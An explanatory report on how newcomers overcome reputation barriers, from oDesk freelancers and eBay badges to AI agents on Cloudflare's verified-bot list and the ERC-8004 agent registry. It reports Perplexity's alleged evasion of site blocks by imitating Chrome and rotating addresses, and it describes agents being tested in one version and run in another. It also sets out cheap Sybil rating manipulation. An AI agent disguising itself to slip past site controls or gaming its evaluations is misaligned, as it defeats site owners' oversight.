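Suppose that managing a worker costs an employer $10 of time per job, and that one newcomer in four does work worth $20 while the rest do work worth nothing. A newcomer's work is then worth $5 on average, so the employer loses an average of $5 even if the newcomer works free. If the newcomer turns out to be good and the rating is public, employers bid the pay up to $10 a job, which leaves them no profit. Over ten more jobs the worker earns $100. A test therefore produces an average of $25 in later pay (a quarter of $100) for a loss of $5, but the employer who ran it gets none of the $25.

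Trying out unknown sellers, which economists call exploration, is a public good because people can benefit from it without contributing to it. Private buyers do too little of it. When a site publishes every rating, they gain no private information that might reward them for exploring. More than half of oDesk's employers also posted only one job, so they had no later hiring to improve.

A newcomer in this example would be willing to pay $5 for the test. Pallais shows that if newcomers could pay, employers would hire the efficient number of them. But oDesk did not allow negative wages, and a worker in a poor country couldn't easily send money to an American firm outside the site.

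Charging less is the next best option for newcomers, but few do it. Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025), in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*, surveyed novice freelancers and found two likely reasons: they think employers take a low price as a sign of poor work, and they are unsure how good they are. Low prices can also distort ratings. In the model behind *Harvesting Ratings*, customers rate value for money, so a bad newcomer can get good ratings by charging little. Good ratings are then a weaker sign of quality, which makes entry less attractive to good newcomers.

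### Agencies that vouch for novices

Someone who can collect part of a newcomer's later earnings has a reason to pay to test that newcomer. On oDesk, small agencies formed to do this, which surprised the site's managers. Successful workers founded most of them and then recruited inexperienced ones. Each member's profile showed the agency's name and average rating.

Stanton and Thomas (2016), in *Landing the first job*, found that workers who belonged to an agency did much better at the start of their careers. They studied 83,029 people outside the United States who began applying for work between August 2008 and December 2009, of whom 10,751 belonged to an agency from their first application. Of the agency members, 27% found at least one job, compared with 10% of the others. After adjusting for differences in skills, country and type of work, Stanton and Thomas estimated the members' advantage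 at 75% or more. Members who found work did so after a median of three applications, compared with ten for non-members, and their first hourly pay was about 20% higher than that of similar non-members.

Workers were not assigned to agencies at random, so agencies may have picked better people. Stanton and Thomas therefore looked at 1,433 people who had started applying alone before they joined an agency. Within days of the agency's name appearing on their profiles, these workers asked for about 8.6% more per hour. They also found work after fewer applications than people who stayed independent. A worker's skill hardly changes in four days, so employers were probably responding to the agency's name. Employers could be right to do so if agencies chose well, and agency members' first projects did succeed slightly more often than other workers' (62% against 57%).

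Agency members' advantage was largest when workers were new, and it faded as independent workers built records of their own. Between the first and fourth job, independent workers' pay rose by 33% and agency members' pay by 14%.

Agencies risked their own reputations when they vouched for someone, because a member's bad rating stayed permanently in the agency's average. An agency that received a bad rating became much more likely to stop adding members. Without this kind of penalty, anyone who vouches for others could sell endorsements to anybody.

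The agency's head took about 5% or 6% of newcomers' wages and could delete a member's individual ratings if the member left. A worker who wanted to become independent after a year of earning good reviews might have to start again without them. More than 97% of memberships lasted for the worker's whole career on the site. Agencies also relied on personal acquaintance. Members often came from one city and shared a background, so a capable person who knew nobody got no benefit.

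The marketplace itself could also pay for testing. oDesk kept 10% of each transaction, so it would have collected about $5,200 of the extra $52,000 that workers earned in the six months after Pallais's experiment. Hiring for the experiment cost about $16,000. If oDesk had paid for it, the site would have recovered only about a third of its money in half a year, although it could have recovered more by testing people on work that somebody needed. The marketplace may therefore do too little testing, even though it is the party best placed to pay for it.

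### A bonus for entrants

Government purchasing raises the same problem on a much larger scale. American federal agencies must consider a contractor's past performance, and senators worried that this shut out new and small firms. European Union rules mostly forbade considering past performance until recently, partly for fear that officials would use it to favour local incumbents. In *Past performance and entry in procurement*, Butler, Carbone and colleagues (2020) ran a laboratory experiment to test whether buyers had to choose between rewarding good records and attracting newcomers.

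In an experiment in Rome, 243 people played a game of three auctions. Two players, the incumbents, bid in all three, and the lowest bidder won and chose whether to supply high or low quality. High quality cost €2.00 to produce and low quality €1.50. Before the third auction, a newcomer who could make the low-quality good for €0.125 decided whether to bid or stay out and collect €1.00.

In one version the buyer ignored past conduct. In the other three, an incumbent who had just supplied high quality received double its bid if it won the next auction. That incumbent could bid as low as €0.75 and still cover its costs, so the newcomer had to bid €0.74 to be sure of winning. The experimenters varied the newcomer's bonus on its own bid.

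| Newcomer's bonus | Payment on a €0.74 bid | Newcomer's profit | Predicted choice | Entry compared with no reputation system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0.74 | €0.615 | Stay out | Slightly lower, not significant |
| Bid × 1.5 | €1.11 | €0.985 | About even | Significantly higher |
| Bid × 2 | €1.48 | €1.355 | Enter | Significantly higher |

Rewarding good records raised quality whether or not newcomers received a bonus. In the first auction, about 80% of winners supplied high quality, compared with 18% when the buyer ignored past performance. Both newcomer bonuses also raised entry by eight to ten percentage points. The middle bonus added about 5% to the buyer's costs, which was not statistically significant, while the full bonus added about 12%. Butler and colleagues had not expected these gains to add so little to the buyer's costs. They suggest that the reward system made it harder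 for bidders to coordinate on high prices, but their experiment could not test this.

The middle bonus for newcomers matched the average score in a market where one of the two incumbents had performed well, and it gave the buyer the best overall result. A reputation system therefore does not have to start newcomers at the bottom.

The experiment provides little evidence about how newcomers behave after they win. The newcomer could take part only in the last auction, after which nobody's record mattered, so supplying high quality could only lose it money. The rise in quality came mainly from incumbents in the first two auctions. The experimenters also gave the newcomer lower production costs than its rivals, and a bonus is worth less where newcomers have no such advantage. A player who had behaved badly also could not return as a new entrant to collect the bonus, as a dishonest seller online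 might.

### A rarer badge

The badges that marketplaces give to trusted sellers also affect entry. *Certification, Reputation and Entry* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) compares many of eBay's product markets after eBay made its badge harder to earn. More new sellers entered after the change, and the increase was greatest in markets where more existing sellers had lost the badge. A 2018 version of the study reports that entry rose to a new stable level and that overall quality improved slightly. Some incumbents also improved their service to keep the badge.

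This is probably because a newcomer without a badge looks worse when most rivals have one. When the badge becomes rare, many good sellers lack it too, so a newcomer no longer stands out. The change drew in more very good sellers and more very bad ones. A very good newcomer can hope to win a badge that now means more, while a very bad one benefits from being grouped with decent sellers who have just lost theirs.

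eBay did not raise the standard at random, and markets where many sellers lost the badge may have differed in other ways. The published version, *Raising the Bar* (2023), concentrates on quality and on what incumbents did, so the result on entry deserves a little more caution than the others. Research by Elfenbein on eBay's British site fits the explanation, though. The badge there helped most where few competitors had it, and it helped sellers with short records more than those with long ones. A badge that requires years of history is therefore unavailable to the very sellers who would gain most from it.

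### Hiding some of the incumbents' reviews

In *Ratings design and Barriers to Entry*, Vellodi (2026) argues that reviews go to the wrong firms and proposes that sellers who are already highly rated stop receiving them. A new firm wants feedback quickly, because good reviews could fill its order book. A top-rated firm already sells everything it can, so further reviews can only harm it. But customers favor the top-rated firms and review them, so new firms have to wait for feedback.

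A simplified example shows how hiding reviews could help. Suppose 100 cleaning firms are thinking of entering a city, of which 40 are good and 60 are bad, and no firm knows which kind it is. After a first round of reviews, the 40 good firms and ten lucky bad ones have high ratings, and the other 50 close. If reviews continue, customers soon identify the ten bad firms, and only the 40 good ones survive. If the site freezes the ratings after the first round, all 50 highly rated firms survive.

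Each firm therefore has a 40% chance of lasting success with full reviews and a 50% chance with frozen ratings. If lasting success is worth $10,000, the expected return is $4,000 with full reviews, ignoring the little that the lucky ten earn before customers find them out, and $5,000 with frozen ratings. If setting up costs $4,500, entry is worthwhile only with frozen ratings. Customers then face a one-in-five chance that a highly rated firm is bad, but with full reviews they would have no cleaner to hire.

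In Vellodi's full model, some firms enter under either policy, because a shortage of firms eventually pushes customers towards newcomers. Vellodi considers policies that ignore a share of a firm's reviews, with the share depending on the firm's rating, and proves that the best of these for customers has this form, which he calls tenure. The extra firms that enter make up for the bad ones that keep their places.

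This result is theoretical and depends mainly on the assumptions that each firm can serve only a limited number of customers and that prices cannot change. When Vellodi lets prices adjust, showing every review becomes the best policy, because a newcomer can attract customers by charging less and a popular firm can raise its price.

### When the newcomer is software

Pallais needed ten hours of each worker's time to learn about that worker. An evaluator can run an AI agent on a thousand tasks at once, and the results apply to every copy of the same version. The 82 flawless jobs that the better agent needed in the earlier example could take an afternoon. Caution is therefore a weaker reason for a site to make a new agent wait months for ordinary customers.

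Pallais notes that tests of skill may not capture a worker's dedication, and bulk tests of agents may likewise miss rare failures in long jobs that involve real money. An operator can also submit one version for testing and run another, much as nearly 59,000 apps turned fraudulent after Apple had approved them in 2025. A site could repeat the test without warning, which costs far less with software than with people.

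Testing would remain a public good, because one buyer's published results would help every other buyer. But unlike oDesk's novices, an agent's developer can pay for the test by commissioning an evaluation, giving free trials or promising refunds. This should shorten the cold start for companies with money, but it does less for small developers. Free trials could also fill the ratings with praise for low prices.

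Copying makes the newcomer's position worse in one respect, because a leading AI agent can serve almost any number of customers as long as its operator can rent the computing power. A popular freelancer runs out of hours, and the next customer has to try somebody else. On eBay, a collector who wanted a particular lot of postcards had to buy it from whoever was selling it, which helps to explain how accounts with no feedback sold more than half of their lots. If two agents offer the same service at the same price, even a slight preference for the one with a record could send it every job, so an 8% gap in willingness to pay may understate what newcomers stand to lose.

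The case for tenure also weakens if the best agent can serve everyone, because there is then no shortage for extra firms to relieve. Tenure assumes, too, that a firm's quality never changes, but a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight and keep the agent's old rating. Freezing an incumbent's record would then hide a decline. It would also remove the penalty for misconduct, which is the reason newcomers have to pay dues.

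Entry bonuses carry over better to AI agents, if each party can collect them only once. Software can create new identities in bulk, so a bonus for every new name would reward whitewashing. A marketplace could tie the bonus to a verified operator and limit it to small jobs to cap the loss from a dishonest entrant. The right size for the bonus is less clear, because people made the choices in all of these experiments, and AI models that choose between agents may weigh a record quite differently.

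## Cloudflare's directory: how a website decides which agents to admit

An AI agent cannot earn a rating until a website lets it in. More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, whose network receives each visitor's request before the site does and can block it. In June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, put bots' share of requests for web content at 57.4% (PPC Land, 2026). Few site owners have time to judge every bot, so many rely on Cloudflare's list.

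### How an agent signs its requests

Bots have traditionally identified themselves with a user agent, a line of text in each request that gives the bot's name, but any program can copy another bot's user agent. Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, lets an operator sign its agent's requests instead, much as DKIM lets a company sign its email.

The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a file at a fixed location on its own website. Whenever the agent requests a page, it adds the address of the operator's website and signs part of the request with the private key. The signature covers the name of the site the agent is visiting and an expiry time, so somebody who intercepts it can't use it on another site or after it expires. The site, or Cloudflare on its behalf, fetches the public key and checks the signature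 against it. If the signature is valid, the request came from someone who holds the operator's private key.

OpenAI, Browserbase and Manus already sign their requests this way, according to wal.sh's *Bot Operator Contract Surface*. Visa and Mastercard have built their schemes for shopping agents on the same method, according to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*.

A valid signature gives the site a key and a web address, both of which a spammer could have set up the same day. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) calls keys "a pseudonymous form of identity". The agent's operator can also publish a card with its name, contact details, purpose and expected request rate, but the operator writes the card itself, so most of these details are unverified.

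Under the original proposal, sites would admit any signed agent by default, even one from an unknown operator, then slow down or contact the operator if its agent made too many requests. Cloudflare's own products do not admit unknown operators by default.

### From a signature to the Verified label

An operator that wants its agent on Cloudflare's list fills in a form explaining who runs the bot, what it does, how it uses the pages it reads and how it proves its identity. If Cloudflare approves, the bot appears in BotBase, a database of known bots that Cloudflare launched in July 2026. Anyone can browse the database on Radar, Cloudflare's public site for internet statistics.

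Instead of a signature, Cloudflare also accepts a published list of IP addresses with a stable user agent, or reverse DNS, which looks up the domain name for an IP address. To become Verified, a bot must also behave acceptably. Since July 2026, bots that reproduce whole pages have not qualified.

Bot Fight Mode, Cloudflare's basic tool for blocking unwanted bots, and its rule templates for enterprise customers used to let every Verified bot through. In *Your site, your rules*, a post from 1 July, Cloudflare (2026) announced that the Verified label would now only make a bot eligible. The site owner decides whether to allow the bot's category, such as Search, Agent (bots that act for a person in real time) or Training (bots that collect data for AI models). Cloudflare kept blocking bots without the label by default.

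Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots* states that when a website owner blocks a category of bots, the block covers Verified bots in that category and similar bots without the Verified label.

| Owner's setting for agents | Agent with the Verified label | Agent without the label |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Gets in | Blocked if the site uses Cloudflare's standard bot blocking |
| Block on pages with ads | Gets in on other pages | As above, and blocked on pages with ads if recognised as an agent |
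| Block on all pages | Blocked | Blocked if recognised as an agent |

An unlisted agent that identifies itself therefore never does better than a listed one, and does worse on sites that welcome agents but use the standard bot blocking. An agent that drives an ordinary browser without identifying itself can sometimes pass for a person, so treating unlisted agents strictly when they identify themselves gives their operators a reason to hide them.

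### How admission has changed

Cloudflare's older rules, set out in its *Verified Bots Policy* and still current in November 2025, required a bot to make more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains. Its makers also had to intend it for widespread use. Cloudflare set the traffic minimum because it studied samples of traffic and could not find smaller bots in them.

A crawler could meet the minimum in 17 minutes by making 1,000 requests at the policy's limit of one a second. An agent that acts only when a customer asks for something would have found it much harder. If it loaded 20 pages per task and each customer used it twice a week, it would have needed 50 tasks a day, or 175 regular customers, to reach 1,000 requests a day. If only a fifth of the sites it visited used Cloudflare, it would have needed about 875 customers. In that case, a startup with 300 customers couldn't have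 qualified, however well its agent behaved. Measuring agents by their traffic through Cloudflare therefore created a cold-start problem, because the startup would have had to find more customers while sites using Cloudflare were blocking its agent.

Cloudflare opened another route for agents in August 2025, when Lee's *The age of agents* introduced signed agents, a list for software that end users direct. To be listed, an agent's platform had to sign its requests with Web Bot Auth and follow a separate policy. The first four were ChatGPT agent, Goose (an open-source agent from the payments company Block), and the remote browsers of two startups, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare had chosen these four as partners, but anyone could apply from the same day.

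In July 2026 Cloudflare merged the two lists and published a shorter set of requirements.

| | Verified bots, November 2025 | Verified bots, since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | More than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains | No minimum listed |
| Purpose | Widespread use, helpful or harmless, no scrapers | Disclosed honestly |
| Conduct | At most one request a second | Reasonable request rates, and no observed evasion or attacks |
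| User-directed agents | Separate list of signed agents | Same list, labelled "Intermediary" |

Cloudflare appears to have dropped the traffic minimum, since the current page doesn't include it. The conduct requirement has also changed. Cloudflare once, in effect, required a long record, but now it requires that a bot not have been caught evading owners' preferences or attacking sites. A bot that started yesterday can meet that condition as easily as one that has crawled the web for a decade.

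The older policy barred scrapers, while the 2026 classification includes a category for bots that collect data, with price scraping as an example. An honest scraping company can now declare what it does, and site owners can decide whether to admit it.

A more open list is also easier for a cheat to rejoin. Cloudflare checks that an operator controls a key, an address range or a domain, but these are cheap to replace. An obscure scraper that Cloudflare removes could come back with a new domain and a clean history. This is the whitewashing that puts newcomers at a disadvantage in Friedman and Resnick's model. A famous company can't do this without giving up its name. Removal therefore penalizes a well-known operator more than an anonymous one, which is the reverse of incumbency bias.

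### Seven times as many applicants

Laxman reports in *BotBase for Operators*, a Cloudflare post from 28 August 2026, that the number of new bots operators submit each year has grown about sevenfold since 2023. Until then, a staff member judged every application against an internal rubric while the applicant waited. Operators told Cloudflare that the process felt like a "black box", and they had to email support to learn whether anyone had looked at an application.

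Software now does the first review. It checks whether the bot duplicates one already in the database and whether its user agent is specific enough to tell it apart from others. Most importantly, it tests the proof of identity by fetching the list of addresses, confirming the reverse DNS or validating the signature. A bot that passes can enter the database immediately. If a check fails, the software marks the problem and sends the application to a person.

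This should help small operators most. Even under the old system, a large AI company could probably phone someone at Cloudflare, while a two-person startup could only wait. All three automatic checks concern identity, and a newcomer can pass them on its first day. Its conduct matters only after it starts visiting sites.

Cloudflare has given conflicting accounts of whether rejected applicants can see the reason in its dashboard. Laxman wrote that the dashboard would show the reason, with steps the operator could take before trying again. But Cloudflare tells operators in its documentation on Verified bots that the dashboard does not show the reason and that they should contact support. That passage can't predate the launch, because it also describes the new page for tracking submissions. Perhaps the feature came late, or nobody has corrected the text.

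The difference matters to a small company, which could otherwise mistake a correctable fault in its address list for a judgment that it can't be trusted. Senders unknown to Gmail have the same trouble working out why an email bounced.

Outsiders also can't tell whether large applicants do better. Cloudflare has given no acceptance or rejection rates, as Relevant Audience pointed out, and there appear to be no public figures broken down by operator size. It hasn't published review times either. It could now produce all of these easily, because its system has recorded a status for each application since the launch. The rejection rate for first-time applicants and the median wait for companies with fewer than ten employees would be better evidence about bias than policy text.

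### The September defaults

Some of the most important decisions concern whole categories of bot. In its July post, Cloudflare said that from 15 September 2026, for domains new to its network, it would block Training and Agent bots by default on pages with advertising but still allow Search bots. Cloudflare reasoned that an advertisement shows the owner wants a human to see the page, and that search engines send visitors back.

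This default would have treated an unknown startup's Verified agent exactly like ChatGPT's. It would still have favoured incumbents with established search engines, because they could go on reading those pages to build their indexes, while a newcomer whose product fetches pages when a user asks a question could not read them.

Cloudflare revised the plan before it took effect. Under the changes in Lee's *Say it once*, published on 21 August, new customers that don't rely on advertising start with none of the three categories blocked. Those that tick a box to say they earn money from ads get a default that refuses training. The revision mentions only Training for these sites, which suggests that Cloudflare dropped the automatic block on agents. But PPC Land was still describing the July plan a week later, and it is not clear which version new customers received on 15 September.

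Cloudflare also changed how it treated Google, Apple and Microsoft. Their crawlers gather pages for both search and AI training, and Cloudflare had argued in July that this gave established search companies an unfair advantage. A small site has to accept training from such a crawler, because refusing it would remove the site from search results. Newer companies can't make the same demand, and Cloudflare thought this tempted them to evade the rules. Its July plan was to apply the strictest relevant rule to any crawler with several purposes, so a site that blocked Training would also have blocked Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot.

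In August Cloudflare offered such crawlers a way to stay. Their operators must respect a site's choice to refuse training and let the site opt out of AI summaries. They must also report which pages they made available for training, and show publicly that refusing training doesn't harm a site's search results.

Browser makers gave Symantec extra time because dropping it would have broken too many websites. Googlebot has similar protection because most site owners would sooner switch off a Cloudflare setting than vanish from Google. Cloudflare's conditions do require real concessions, and they apply to any company with a mixed crawler. A new search company can avoid them by running two separate crawlers, which costs a small firm little. But Lee also wrote that Cloudflare would keep working with the large bot operators, which may give them more say than a newcomer in any later conditions.

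### Cloudflare's own interests

Cloudflare sells some of the services on its list, including Browser Rendering, a remote browser that developers can use to run agents. When it announced signed agents in August 2025, it put Browser Rendering in the new category alongside Browserbase and Anchor Browser, which sell similar services.

Cloudflare listed its own product, Browser Rendering, but this is weak evidence of favouritism because it listed two rivals at the same time. Cloudflare also said that Browser Rendering did not qualify as a verified bot under the rules of the time, since its customers decide where it goes. Its detection software always gives Browser Rendering's traffic a score of 1, which means certainly automated. When the lists merged in July 2026, signed agents became Verified as a group, so Browser Rendering, if it was still listed, was promoted along with the others.

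Cloudflare's stake in agents has grown since then. In August 2026 it introduced an identity service and digital wallets, which let users give an agent permission to spend their money and a permanent web address as its identity. Fortune (2026) reported that the company sees every online interaction as a chance for commerce. A future version of the list could easily recognise Cloudflare identities faster than others. There is no sign that it does so now, but a rival wallet company would want evidence beyond Cloudflare's own assurance.

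In July 2026 Cloudflare began a pilot that shares network signals with OpenAI, covering roughly 20% of the web, according to PPC Land. The pilot may give OpenAI information about the web that its competitors lack, though it doesn't change who gets onto Cloudflare's list. It also gives Cloudflare a commercial reason to stay on good terms with a company whose bots it judges.

### The dispute with Perplexity

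Perplexity runs an AI search service that answers questions by fetching web pages. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the company of evading websites' blocks on its declared crawler by sending requests from changing network addresses, under a user agent that imitated Chrome on a Mac. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from the verified list and added rules to detect the disguised traffic.

Cloudflare also ran its test on ChatGPT, as it reported in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. OpenAI's fetcher read the test site's robots.txt file, which forbade crawling, and stopped. When Cloudflare removed that rule but served a block page, the fetcher stopped again, and Cloudflare saw no further visits under other names.

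Perplexity replied that its agents act for users. According to Stan Ventures, the company argued that a page it fetches to answer one person's question is not indexed, stored or used for training, and that web infrastructure can't yet tell such an assistant from a malicious scraper. The argument has some merit, because if a person may open a page, it isn't obvious that their software should need separate permission. But it doesn't explain why an agent with a right to fetch the page would need to imitate Chrome.

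Cloudflare's rules decide the question against Perplexity because they require every Verified bot to obey robots.txt, even one that acts for a user. This requirement burdens a type of business, whether the company is new or established. OpenAI, which sells a competing service, complied.

Perplexity's removal is good evidence that an established operator can lose its place for misconduct, as DigiNotar's removal showed for certificate authorities. It is weaker evidence of equal treatment, because Cloudflare made the accusation, collected the evidence and imposed the penalty, and Perplexity was far smaller than Google or OpenAI. Only a comparable violation by a company of that size would show whether Cloudflare would remove it as quickly.

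Cloudflare doesn't appear to have restored Perplexity. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*, reported that in October 2026 Cloudflare was still citing the removal as a precedent. The current documentation still gives Perplexity-User as an example of an AI assistant, but this is probably a leftover, since the same list of old categories names "Google Bard", which Google renamed Gemini in 2024.

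### Trust bands

Cloudflare removed Perplexity in a single decision after an investigation. *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026), published on 16 October, describes a Cloudflare system that continuously monitors every Verified bot. It measures whether a bot obeys robots.txt and whether it slows down when a site returns error 429 ("too many requests"). The results become a trust band, a range that shows how consistently the bot respects sites' wishes. Cloudflare plans to publish the bands on Radar and later let customers choose how low a bot can fall before they treat its traffic differently. It has set no date for this.

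Both measures are fair to newcomers because obeying robots.txt takes no history or money. They also let Cloudflare penalize misconduct gradually, so it can mark down a large operator instead of either ignoring a fault or expelling the operator. The certificate system had no such intermediate penalty for years.

The effect on new bots depends on which band they start in and how Cloudflare calculates it. Cloudflare distinguishes the risk of a single request from trust, which it describes as "built over time through repeated and consistent behavior". If the band reflects only the share of a bot's requests that respect site rules, a careful new bot could match an old one within days. If it also rewards a long record, it will put new bots at a disadvantage, as the traffic minimum did, and a site owner who sets a high threshold to keep out misbehaving bots would also keep out well-behaved new ones.

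### The gatekeeping complaint

Agent Community doesn't object to Web Bot Auth itself but finds the current ecosystem "tilted toward Cloudflare's strengths". It calls for a neutral directory, and for portable ways for agents to state their intentions, accept terms and present receipts without depending on a single choke point. Perplexity complains more bluntly that Cloudflare's list can cause a helpful assistant to be treated as a rogue bot.

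Both have something to gain, since Perplexity's product needs other people's pages and Agent Community promotes its own verification scheme. Companies that sell scraped data or remote browsers would also profit from looser controls, so their complaints should be discounted somewhat. But a self-interested objection can be correct, and Browserbase, which is on the list and works with Cloudflare, concedes part of this one. It compares a signed identity to a passport, whose usefulness depends on how many parties accept it. Browserbase has taken on the work of winning that acceptance for its customers, which a newcomer without partners would have to do alone.

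Cloudflare replies that site owners decide which traffic to allow, a point Laxman repeats, and since July the label alone no longer gets a bot in. This is true, and the new categories give even free customers more choice than the single button they had before. But this answer is weaker for newcomers, because an owner who leaves the standard blocking in place has not made a decision about any particular startup. The simple controls for all customers work on whole categories. The July version of BotBase, which made it easy to find a single bot and write a rule for it, was for enterprise customers.

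An unlisted operator also can't easily ask a website owner to reconsider. Laxman describes a feature that would let bot operators ask websites for admission if they can show that they provide value, but calls it a longer-term goal. Until then, an owner who would admit a new shopping agent may never learn that it tried to visit.

Cloudflare also points out that anyone may publish a registry. *Beyond IP lists*, which it wrote with Amazon's agent platform in mind, proposes a simple format for one, a text file with one web address per line, each leading to an operator's keys. A university could maintain a list of research agents on GitHub, or a trade group could email its members a list of approved shopping agents. Cloudflare published demonstration code that lets a web server import several registries at once, and it offers its own list in the same format.

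The format suits newcomers. Amazon wants each customer of its remote browser to sign with a separate key, so that a small developer on the platform can build a record under its own name. The format is also open, so no company can stop another from publishing a rival list.

Whether a rival list matters depends on who consults it. In October 2025 Cloudflare was still working to let customers use outside registries in its bot management. Without that option, a site behind Cloudflare could import the university's list on its own server, but the listed agents might never reach the server, because Cloudflare's network screens requests first. Similarly, Mozilla can legally publish a different set of trusted certificate authorities from Google's, but a new authority still needs Chrome to accept it. Open formats limit a gatekeeper's power only if its customers can replace its list with another. The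 most useful thing Cloudflare could do for its critics is let customers do this in the dashboard.

### The people behind a shared agent

A list of agents works best when a single company controls each agent. A service like ChatGPT's agent carries out instructions from millions of people, and a site that trusts OpenAI doesn't necessarily trust everyone who uses its software. Cloudflare calls this the problem of transitive trust. If one user of a shared agent tests stolen passwords or hoards concert tickets, a site that can identify only the agent must either tolerate the abuse or block all of the agent's users.

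Blocking all of a platform's users over one person's abuse hurts small platforms more than large ones. Suppose that each honest user of an agent makes 20 requests a day to a site's network and one abuser makes 10,000. The abuser accounts for a third of the traffic from a platform with 1,000 honest users, but only 0.05% from a platform with a million. A site owner looking at each platform's total traffic would see the small platform as a nuisance and might not notice the abuse on the large one.

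In July 2026 Cloudflare began experimenting with a header that passes on information about the party behind a request. On 5 November it published a position paper by Bryan Becker, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. The paper lists 14 problems that agents cause for websites, such as disputed purchases and articles whose advertisements nobody sees. Becker proposes that a site and a user should keep the same relationship and responsibilities whether or not an agent stands between them, and sets out a four-level scale of user identity.

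The most practical part, already available to Cloudflare's customers, is the Hashed User ID, a code that stands for one account on a shared agent. It lets a site act against that account without blocking everyone else who uses the agent. Small platforms gain the most, because one abusive user is less likely to get all their users blocked. But the site still depends on the platform to assign the codes honestly and carefully, since a bad operator could give an abuser a new code every day. A site therefore has reason to accept codes only from operators it already trusts, which leaves open how a new operator can earn that trust.

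More identification also has drawbacks for users. Cloudflare acknowledged in July that transitive trust may not extend beyond people who can risk being identifiable, and suggested that privacy-preserving tools, such as rate limits that don't reveal who is making the requests, could serve the rest. A newcomer that sells privacy would be at a disadvantage if sites came to expect a code for every visitor.

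Cloudflare has also announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take these ideas to standards bodies, including the IETF, but it didn't name the members. This makes the effort hard to judge, because large agent companies would probably write quite different standards from a group that includes small developers, publishers and privacy advocates.

The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is standardising only the signature. According to slides on Google's reCAPTCHA, a tool for telling people from bots, presented at an IETF meeting, the group's starting problem is that anti-abuse systems associate automation with abuse, so agents are "guilty by association" and will need special treatment to succeed. A finished standard will let any operator prove who it is on equal terms, but companies such as Cloudflare will still decide who gets the special treatment.

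## An open registry for agents: what the records of ERC-8004 show

Critics of Cloudflare's directory want one that no single company controls. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for listing and rating AI agents, comes close to that. Its records are kept on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly). Anyone can register an agent or rate someone else's, and no company can stop them, so the records show what happens to newcomers when there is no gatekeeper.

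### Three registries and a way to pay

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, published the first draft in August 2025. Two of its three registries went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and had spread to more than 20 networks by September, according to Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*

The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token. The token points to a registration file with the agent's name, its description and the web addresses where other software can reach it. Registering costs only gas, the fee for writing to a blockchain.

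In the Reputation Registry, a client, which can be a person or another agent, rates an agent by recording a number, up to two tags such as "quality" or "uptime", and optionally a link to a longer report. Anyone may rate an agent except its owner and authorised operators. The registry publishes no official score. Anyone who wants an average must supply a list of reviewers to include, because the proposers knew that an average over all reviewers would invite Sybil attacks. They expected others to build services that work out which reviewers to believe.

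The Validation Registry would let independent validators record checks of an agent's work, such as rerunning the task. Singh reports that its designers withdrew it for rework, so buyers who consult the registries have had only ratings to judge agents by.

Agents can pay each other through x402, a payment method built on an old web status code, 402 ("Payment Required"). When an agent requests something, the server replies with the code and a price. The agent then repeats the request with a signed payment attached. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature and transfers the money on a blockchain, usually in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar. ERC-8004 works without x402, but a reviewer can attach proof of an x402 payment to a rating.

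### Many names, few services

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the registrations and ratings on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch to 13 May 2026. Base is a cheaper network that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
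| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no feedback after removing flagged ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the 173,473 registered agents were little more than names. On Ethereum, 53% had no registration file. On BNB Smart Chain, most had valid files, but tens of thousands shared one template that described a trading agent. Xiong and colleagues call the endpoints of the remaining 3%, 4% and 15% live, but they required only that the registration file load, follow the standard and list a service, so the share that worked may be lower. When the data site ASPERN probed 2,579 agent hosts, 683 answered.

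Registrations have kept growing. ASPERN's dashboard showed 941,317 in October, 22% of them with a readable file. Registering requires only a small fee, whereas bots on Cloudflare's list have had their identities checked.

Hardly any of the registered agents have a track record. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (OB-David) reports that about 95% of those on Ethereum had no client feedback by 9 June, and only 35 had feedback from more than four clients. These figures don't measure how hard it is for a newcomer to find clients, because most of these agents were probably never looking for any.

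### What a good score costs

The registry's summary function returns a plain average, and a rating can be any number from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸. One extreme rating can therefore outweigh all the others. If an agent has n ratings that average m, a single rating of (n + 1)τ − nm moves its average to any target τ. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to zero.

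A careful buyer could ignore ratings outside the range 0 to 100. An attacker would then need n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) perfect ratings, rounded up, to raise the score of an agent with n ratings averaging m to τ. For example, an agent with six ratings averaging 85 needs three perfect ratings to reach 90. Most agents have so few ratings that the median agent needed only one, and 68% to 88% of agents, depending on the network, needed five or fewer.

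One rating is usually enough for the manipulation, so its median cost is the gas for one rating, a quarter of a cent on Base. The money Pallais spent on one worker's test job would pay for about 6,000 invented ratings there.

The sums an attacker could gain are also small so far. Among agents on Base to which Xiong and colleagues could trace at least one x402 payment, the median had received $0.70. That is still 259 times the cost of the manipulation, and the figure excludes payments made through shared wallets or escrow accounts.

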